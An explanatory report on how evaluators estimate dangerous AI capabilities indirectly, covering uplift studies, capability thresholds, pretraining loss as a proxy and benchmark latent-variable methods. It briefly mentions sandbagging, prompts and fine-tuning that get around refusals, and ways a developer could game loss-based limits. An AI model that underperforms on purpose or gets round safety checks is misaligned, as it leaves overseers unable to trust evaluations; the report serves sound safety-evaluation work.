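# Estimating AI Capabilities That Cannot Yet Be Measured Directly

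## Why some AI capabilities cannot be measured directly

Developers of large AI models test what the models can do before releasing them. Many skills are easy to test. To check whether a model can write working code, for example, an evaluator gives it programming problems and runs the code it writes. But no such test exists for some of the abilities that matter most to safety, so evaluators have to infer them from something they can measure, called a proxy.

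The best-known example is a model's ability to help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The direct test would be an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The study would give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then count how many in each group made a weapon. Nobody can ethically run this study. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that running it, or even publishing its results, might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often rely on harmless tasks that resemble the real one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

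The developer still has to decide before release whether the model needs extra safeguards, such as filters on users' questions and the model's answers. In 2025 several companies added them because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow their definition from the philosophy of human abilities. They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They count a model as trying to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output, and they take no position on whether models have intentions.

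They check this by changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to print 57 for every question also gets the original sum right, but its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. In practice, this problem commonly takes the form of memorised test answers. In an older case, researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs, so its good score on those pairs was poor evidence of causal reasoning. The word "reliably" excludes lucky answers, because a program that strings words together at random will eventually produce any correct answer, and nobody would credit it with knowledge for doing so.

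A model is a mathematical function that does nothing useful until someone supplies a prompt and a procedure for turning its numbers into text. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt and procedure as background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should record about such conditions, including the tools available to the model and the limit on how much computation it may use to answer. Changing these conditions can change the result greatly, so a usable definition of capability has to specify them. A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, under a stated computation limit, set of tools and degree of elicitation. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a short round of further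 training).

Performance is what a model does on a particular occasion, and it can fall short of the model's capability. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries gets them wrong in a badly lit room, though he still has the skill. Propensity, the tendency to use a capability, is distinct from both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with high communication skill but a low tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. The paper introduces tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task scores. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks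 the skill or the tendency to use it.

Safety training shows how much a model's propensity to do something can differ from its ability to do it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this changes how often the model tries but has little effect on how well it does when it tries. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the refusals and that cleverly written prompts get around them. They acknowledge a hard case, hypothetical when they wrote, in which the training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try. Most people would be inclined to say that the model had lost the ability, but under their definition it might still have it. For an evaluator worried about misuse, a refusal is evidence about propensity, and someone who steals the model or finds the right prompt may never encounter one.

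### Five obstacles to a direct test

Danger and illegality also rule out tests other than the weapons experiment. Harding and Sharadin mention the ability to convince people with depression to harm themselves, and a realistic trial of that ability would itself cause such harm.

Tests also become less informative as models approach the highest scores, which evaluators call saturation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report that the best models now approach or exceed expert scores on a range of tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators interpreted results on these tests by comparing them with expert scores. Once several models have passed the expert score, a further gain of a few points gives little idea of how much more a novice could achieve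 in a laboratory with the newer model.

A third difficulty is that tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Evaluators have limited time and may not find the prompt or tools that would bring out its full capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and a way to work through long tasks) to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured. Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

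Sometimes there is no finished model to test, or nobody has tested it yet. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring safeguards during development against "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's most severe class. A company that follows such a rule has to estimate what a partly trained model can do or will soon be able to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so if a model improves between two rounds of testing, the improvements go unmeasured until the next round. Outsiders are in a worse position because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

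The remaining obstacle is scale. Automated AI research is one of the three dangers that METR found most often in company policies. The worry is that AI models could speed up AI development by doing research at the level of human experts. An evaluator can give a model one experiment and grade the result, but the speed of a research programme also depends on which questions people choose to pursue, how they divide the computing power and how soon they abandon a bad idea. No test task is large enough to capture models, staff and machines working together over months.

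### Thresholds, and the difference between ruling in and ruling out

Estimates of these capabilities usually matter because they help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer must apply stated safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and METR found thresholds in nine of those policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

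Unlike test results, the biological thresholds are claims about what people could do with a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and deploy biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's concerns people with low to medium resources, and the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. Harding and Sharadin distinguish such claims from claims about the model alone, because inexperienced programmers might create malware with a model that could not create it by itself. Carro and colleagues likewise leave studies of human users out of their framework for capability evaluations. Even a perfect account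 of what a model can do by itself would therefore only partly settle whether it meets one of these thresholds. Under the European code, the tiers should also be measurable, which is hard to reconcile with thresholds like these. The policies of xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This makes it easy to detect when a model crosses a threshold, but it remains unclear whether the scores have much to do with the harm.

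Ruling a capability in means showing that a model is above a threshold, and ruling it out means showing, with stated confidence, that the model is below it. Ruling out is much harder because of how capability is defined. Under the full version of Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions. An evaluator can therefore rule a capability in by finding one such set, but ruling it out requires showing that attempts do not reliably succeed under any set, including those with prompts nobody has written and tools nobody has built.

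A single success can show that a model has a capability, provided that luck or memory cannot explain it. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question could be a guess, so better evidence would be a model breaking into a well-defended computer system by a route that no one had described before. How much reliability to demand also depends on the stakes, and Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful abilities a single occurrence may be cause for concern. No number of failures can prove that a model lacks a capability, but failures are still evidence, and fifty failed attempts by a skilled team with good tools are better evidence than five by a hurried one. Evaluators can use statistics to bound how often the model would succeed under the conditions they tried, but not under conditions that nobody tried. In practice, they can rule out a capability only for a given budget and a given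 effort at elicitation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon.

Both claims can be true because the logical asymmetry concerns whether a model can do the task it is tested on, while Righetti's concerns what that task implies about a harder one. Suppose answering the questions is necessary for helping with the weapon, and much easier. Then a model that cannot answer them cannot help with the weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help. A failed test is therefore reassuring only if the model really lacks the ability, and did not fail because of a bad prompt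 or sandbagging. Someone also has to argue, for each test separately, that the easier task is necessary for the harder one.

### From a proxy to a decision

When evaluators cannot test a capability directly, they reason in steps, usually without listing them. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that nobody can observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI. Evaluators instead test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen, and use the score as a proxy.

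Next comes an assumed link from the proxy to the capability, in this case that a model able to convey the right knowledge on paper could also help in a laboratory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI tests, argue that every benchmark score depends on some assumption of this sort, even when the benchmark seems to measure the skill itself. The usual practice of averaging correct answers amounts to what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score *φ* is the sum of a true score *θ* and an error *ε*:

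*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

The theory takes the error to be zero on average and unrelated to ability, so that over many questions it washes out. Jo and Wilson think this tolerable for human examinees and false for current AI systems, whose scores shift in systematic ways with the phrasing of a question (*s*), the settings of the model (*r*) and the surrounding context (*g*). A more realistic equation is

*φ* = *θ* + *s* + *r* + *g* + *ε*

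and asking more questions in the same style does nothing to remove the three middle terms. A different theory of the link can also give a different answer from the same data. Under item response theory, which allows for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, two models with the same percentage correct can receive different estimates of ability.

The link turns the score into an estimate, which needs a range wide enough to cover doubt about the link as well as noise in the score. For biological weapons the range is wide. Bengio and colleagues list barriers that no written test measures, such as acquiring equipment and obtaining regulated materials, and consider it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the decision is easy. If it straddles the threshold, the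 developer needs a default assumption, either that the capability is absent until someone demonstrates it or that it is present until someone rules it out.

The last step is to revise the estimate when a better measurement arrives. Early uplift studies on biological tasks found small or no effects, mostly not statistically significant. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon. Someone who had relied on the early results had good reason to raise their estimate. It is less clear by how much, because the early studies had small and possibly unrepresentative groups of participants as well as weaker models, and both may have contributed to the change in findings.

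Writers on this subject use "conservative" in two opposite ways. Some call an evaluation conservative because it reports only what testers saw. The worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so such an evaluation tends to understate the danger. This section uses the word in the other sense, as when an engineer assumes a heavier load than a bridge will probably bear. A conservative default is to assume that a model has a dangerous capability until evidence rules it out, which tends to overstate what the model can do. A safety document that calls its estimate conservative may mean either, so the reader has to work out whether the estimate is more likely to be too low or too high.

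## Estimating capability from training compute and prediction error

A developer has some evidence about a model's abilities before the model can be tested on tasks. The developer knows how much computation the training run will use, and during the run can measure how well the unfinished model predicts text. Both measures are convenient proxies because they require no dangerous experiment and are available long before the finished model. But they are far removed from the dangerous abilities an evaluator wants to know about. Predicting the next word of a document is harmless, so the evaluator has to infer those abilities from the model's skill at prediction.

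### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For ordinary language models a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

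Anyone who knows the plan for a training run can do this calculation before the run starts. That makes compute attractive to lawmakers, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But compute is an input to training, and it is evidence about capability only because researchers have found a fairly regular relation between compute and how well the resulting model predicts text.

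### Prediction error and the power law

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

To measure how well a base model predicts, developers set aside some text that it never trains on, called held-out text. They record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

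*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. *L* is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or just loss, and lower is better. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would score 0.

If the held-out text has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. Their average is the loss, *L*, which is 1.03. Converting the loss back into a probability gives *e*⁻ᴸ, or 0.36. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities (the cube root of their product), and it is lower than their ordinary average of 0.5 because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A single probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

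In 2020 a group that included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss falls as a power law in compute. A common form of the relation is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵃ

*E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers estimate *k* and *a* from small training runs and extrapolate to a large one. The 2020 fit had no *E* term and an exponent *a* of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by only about 11%. Developers could nonetheless forecast these gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

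The constants hold only for one way of training, and developers keep finding better ones. Improved architectures, cleaner data and better training procedures all lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. If we use the 2020 exponent for illustration, a developer with unchanged methods would need about nine times the compute to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.68. With methods nine times as efficient, the developer could do it with the same compute, and someone tracking only compute would miss the improvement. Models below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable each year.

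This is a good reason to prefer loss to compute where both are available. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

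### OpenAI's published figures

Until recently, outsiders could make little use of this method because leading developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He released them to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

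The held-out text is code from OpenAI's own software. The Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot, so every model is tested on the same text. Pachocki chose prediction error on this code because OpenAI now relies on it more than any other measure to judge its pretraining. He concedes that it would be a poor measure of GPT-2 or GPT-3, because their training text left them worse at predicting code than their general abilities would suggest.

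GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained later models specifically to reason this way. According to Pachocki, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

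He gives the most detail about mathematics. OpenAI's staff had been evaluating their models on open problems for more than a year. When they upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began producing what he calls groundbreaking results. Solutions to questions that some of the staff had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

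Pachocki's theory is that loss tracks so many abilities because pretraining builds a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, since predictable text needs fewer bits. He thinks pretraining creates latent abilities, which later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning bring out. He therefore expects loss to stay informative, while each benchmark is useful only for a time. Most modern benchmarks would have been useless for GPT-2, and models had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's day by the time of GPT-4.

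### Converting loss into bits per byte

The figures below are the published ones converted to natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, a base model that the company tested on the same code, is included for comparison.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average (geometric mean) probability per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
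| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Expected window for new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 1.01 to 0.98 |

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (0.693) gives bits per token. The base of the logarithm matters because if the 0.76 were in base 2, the average probability would be 0.59. The expected window is around one bit per token, where the average probability is one half, but there is no known reason for anything special to happen there.

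The step from 0.40 to 0.47 between a chatbot and a system that solves open problems in mathematics becomes a large difference over a whole passage, because the probabilities multiply. The losses of 0.91 and 0.76 differ by 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens. The better model therefore gives a typical 100-token stretch of the code a probability *e*¹⁵ (more than three million) times higher. Some of that advantage presumably comes from following what the program is meant to do, though we can't tell how much from the loss alone.

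These numbers can't be compared directly with another laboratory's. One reason is that developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose laboratories A and B both test their models on the same file of 12,000 bytes. A's tokenizer cuts it into 3,000 tokens, and A's model has a loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 2,280. B's tokenizer cuts it into 4,000 tokens, and B's model assigns the whole file the same probability. Its total loss is therefore also 2,280, but its loss per token is 2,280 ÷ 4,000, or 0.57. B's model would appear to be far past OpenAI's window, even though it predicts the file no better than A's.

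The remedy is to divide by something both laboratories share, such as the length of the file in bytes:

bits per byte = (*L* ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

For A this is 1.096 × 0.25, and for B it is 0.822 × 0.333. Both come to 0.274.

Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizers but not for differences in data. Repetitive code is easier to predict than inventive code, so a laboratory that tests on a more repetitive codebase will report a lower figure for the same model. Training data that resembles the test text also lowers the figure. A fair comparison of two base models requires running both on the same held-out text.

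Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the dataset a special case and suggested that laboratories might in future need to report bits per byte on other datasets. The comparison may slightly favour OpenAI, whose models could have trained on other code written in the same house style. It also covers only base models, so a finished Microsoft product might not match the finished GPT-5.6 Sol.

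### What loss leaves out

Pachocki lists four problems with his measure: figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by building a shared dataset. They seem right, at least for laboratories willing to cooperate. The omission of everything after pretraining is a much more serious problem for loss as a proxy for capability, as OpenAI's own curve shows.

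GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, as Mowshowitz points out in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, but GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Loss alone would therefore have suggested that OpenAI had made little progress. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Scores on task tests from the same period are consistent with this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, dates the general acceleration to the months when developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and models that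 reason in writing.

The loss does not reflect the benefits of reasoning because developers measure it by having the base model assign a probability to the next token immediately, without writing out any working first. Letting the model write five pages of working before it answers a mathematics question may turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the prediction test does not include that step. The loss also misses the effects of reinforcement learning, which takes place after the measurement.

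A defender of loss could answer that GPT-4's base model already had the ability to reason, and that OpenAI only learned how to bring it out. This fits Pachocki's account of pretraining. But if this is right, loss is less useful to an evaluator, because a capability depends on a stated degree of elicitation, and loss would track what a model could do under elicitation methods that may not exist yet. GPT-4's 0.91 did not change when reasoning models arrived. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the danger could arrive without any further fall in loss.

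Prediction error also doesn't correspond to a specific task, which causes a different problem. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a model with a low loss is not necessarily accurate. A model achieves a low loss by predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If most writers get a fact wrong in the same way, a model that is better at prediction will predict that mistake.

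It is also hard to predict a particular ability from a loss. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted it. One company matched a loss of 0.99 to conversation, 0.91 to reasoning and 0.76 to mathematics, and did so afterwards, from a handful of models. Most things about OpenAI's models, including the post-training, were improving over the same years, so almost any quantity that changed steadily would have correlated with the mathematics results. The record gives some reason to expect that a large fall in loss will bring new abilities, but no basis for saying whether they will include skill in chemistry or in deceiving evaluators, which a developer needs to know when deciding which safeguards to build.

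### The steep fall in 2026

After its long flat stretch, OpenAI's loss began to drop quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the 0.70–0.68 window would take OpenAI about five or six months at the newer rate and roughly three years at the older one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the change in slope is real and whether it will last.

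Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. A small dataset is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because all the models were tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage will tend to raise every model's loss. It would be more worrying if newer models had trained on data resembling this code, because their losses would then fall faster than their general abilities rose.

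Mowshowitz also mentions that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, from cl100k to o200k, with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer, and each longer token is harder to predict. Without a correction, models from GPT-4o onwards would look slightly worse than they should beside GPT-4, and the flat stretch would be partly a result of the switch. But the switch came in 2024, so it cannot explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

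If the fall is real, one possible explanation is fairly mundane. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fix let OpenAI apply its accumulated improvements together and then use computing power it had not been able to exploit. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation and faults the METR analysis for leaving it out.

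OpenAI's explanation is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If he and gw are right, much of the fall was catching up, and it would be a mistake to project 0.156 a year far into the future. Pachocki still thinks AI systems could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, like those he saw in mathematics, which would keep the curve steep for a different reason.

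### Gaming and the unknown floor

So far, developers have had an incentive to make their losses as low as possible. If regulators or industry agreements set limits based on loss, a developer might want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss less obviously. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 assigned one token in every thousand a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Each such token would add 100 to the total loss, raising the average to about 0.86. That would cancel two-thirds of the apparent progress since GPT-4 while leaving the model's other predictions unchanged.

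An auditor who read the training code would probably catch this. Other cases are harder to judge, because a developer might have legitimate reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to use an unusual tokenizer, and either choice would raise the loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and methods and, if they have doubts, train the model further to recover any ability the developer had hidden. But this extra training is a form of elicitation, which measuring loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

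Even an honestly reported figure is hard to interpret when nobody knows *E*, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. If *E* for OpenAI's code is 0.50, a model whose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed 0.08 of a possible 0.26, or 31%. If *E* is 0.65, the same drop removes 0.08 of a possible 0.11, or 73%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach *E*, with smaller drops in loss corresponding to larger gains in intelligence. If OpenAI's curve flattens again, pretraining may have stalled, as it apparently did in 2024, or the models may be close to *E* and still becoming much more capable.

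## Estimating capability from scores on other tests

Once a model has finished training, evaluators can give it tasks. Its scores reflect post-training and reasoning, which prediction error leaves out. The available tests may not cover the ability an evaluator is worried about, but models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so an evaluator can use a model's scores on some tests to estimate how it would do on one it has never taken.

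Psychologists do the same with people. They can't observe a person's intelligence, so they infer it from scores on many different tests. They call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

The simplest version gives each model one number, its ability, and each test two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work out all of these together from a table of scores, using the formula

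score = *σ*(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here *σ* is the sigmoid function, *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model with an ability of 150, about where GPT-5 stands on the index, is 10 points above the difficulty of a test rated 140. If the test's slope is 0.1, multiplying 10 by the slope gives 1, and *σ*(1) is 0.73, so the model would score about 73%. On a test of difficulty 150 it would score 50%, because the formula defines difficulty as the ability at which a model scores 50%. With the same slope, it would score 27% at difficulty 160 and 5% at 180. The slope controls how quickly scores change with ability. With a slope of 0.3, the same model would score 95% at difficulty 140 and 5% at 160.

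Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works despite the gaps because different tests have models in common. If an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, they can be compared through a third model that has taken both. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because they provide too little overlap.

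The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences stay the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's ability is 2.65 on that scale and 150 on Epoch's, and each number is meaningful only relative to others on the same scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100.

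### Scores near the top and bottom

Saturation has a counterpart at the bottom of the scale where, as Epoch AI points out, a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0%. To see how much information is lost near either end, we can run the formula backwards:

ability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to less than one point of ability, while going from 97% to 99% corresponds to about 11 points. On a test of 200 questions, that 11-point difference depends on four answers, so a few mistakes in the answer key could account for all of it. If 3% of the "correct" answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%, and the formula will give it the same ability estimate as a model that really fails 3% of the questions.

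Guessing causes a similar problem for low scores. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. The raw score puts the model 4 points below the test's difficulty, but correcting for guessing puts it 14 points below.

Difficult new tests are also hard to place on the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the data about equally well. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. For a test of a dangerous ability, this error would be unsafe because it would make the ability look further off than it is.

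### Profiles of several abilities

The formula can predict a model's score on a test it hasn't taken only if other models have taken that test, because their scores are needed to estimate its difficulty. Researchers also can't tell from a single ability score why a model failed. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong may not know the chemistry, or it may have made an arithmetic mistake. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by describing what each task requires and estimating several abilities separately.

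Bayesian triangulation was an early attempt, from 2023. The researcher specifies which features make a task hard and which abilities would overcome them. Suppose an agent in a virtual arena has to fetch food. Reaching distant food requires navigation, and finding food behind a wall requires object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. If the agent reaches distant food in plain view but gives up on nearby food behind a wall, navigation is probably not the problem. A program starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and narrows the ranges after each success or failure, so every estimate includes its uncertainty. The method needs results from only one agent and doesn't require a population of others for comparison.

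The method's developers inferred profiles for 68 entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest modelled on animal-cognition experiments, and for 30 synthetic agents tested on object permanence. None was a language model, so the results don't show how accurately the method would predict a current system's scores. The method is also laborious. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such methods need experts to build the cognitive model and label the test items.

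Their own method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), uses a language model for the labelling. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on scales from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

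A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing these abilities with a question's demands can explain some failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To predict success more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

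Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 language models, the newest from around the start of 2025. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. ADeLe averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held back from training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks held back. A language model they fine-tuned to make the same predictions directly from the text matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. This suggests that ADeLe's ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another.

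The Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adds model size to the calculation. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, and first applied factor analysis, a standard way of finding a few latent abilities behind many scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets had in common. This factor rose with the number of parameters, and Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for model size, although it looked like general intelligence.

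In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the model also allows for quirks of each puzzle set. The dominant factor then splits into separate abilities. One, for simple counting and parsing, appears in fairly small AI models. Another, for reasoning steps and things like sarcasm, requires larger ones, and a third, for keeping track of changes over many steps, appears mostly in the largest. But including size may have contributed little to this result, because when Kearns kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, the three main factors accounted for almost the same shares of the variation.

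Kearns held back one puzzle set at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-back set to work out how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for observational scaling laws, an earlier method that also summarises other test scores but doesn't account for the quirks of individual tests. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.561.

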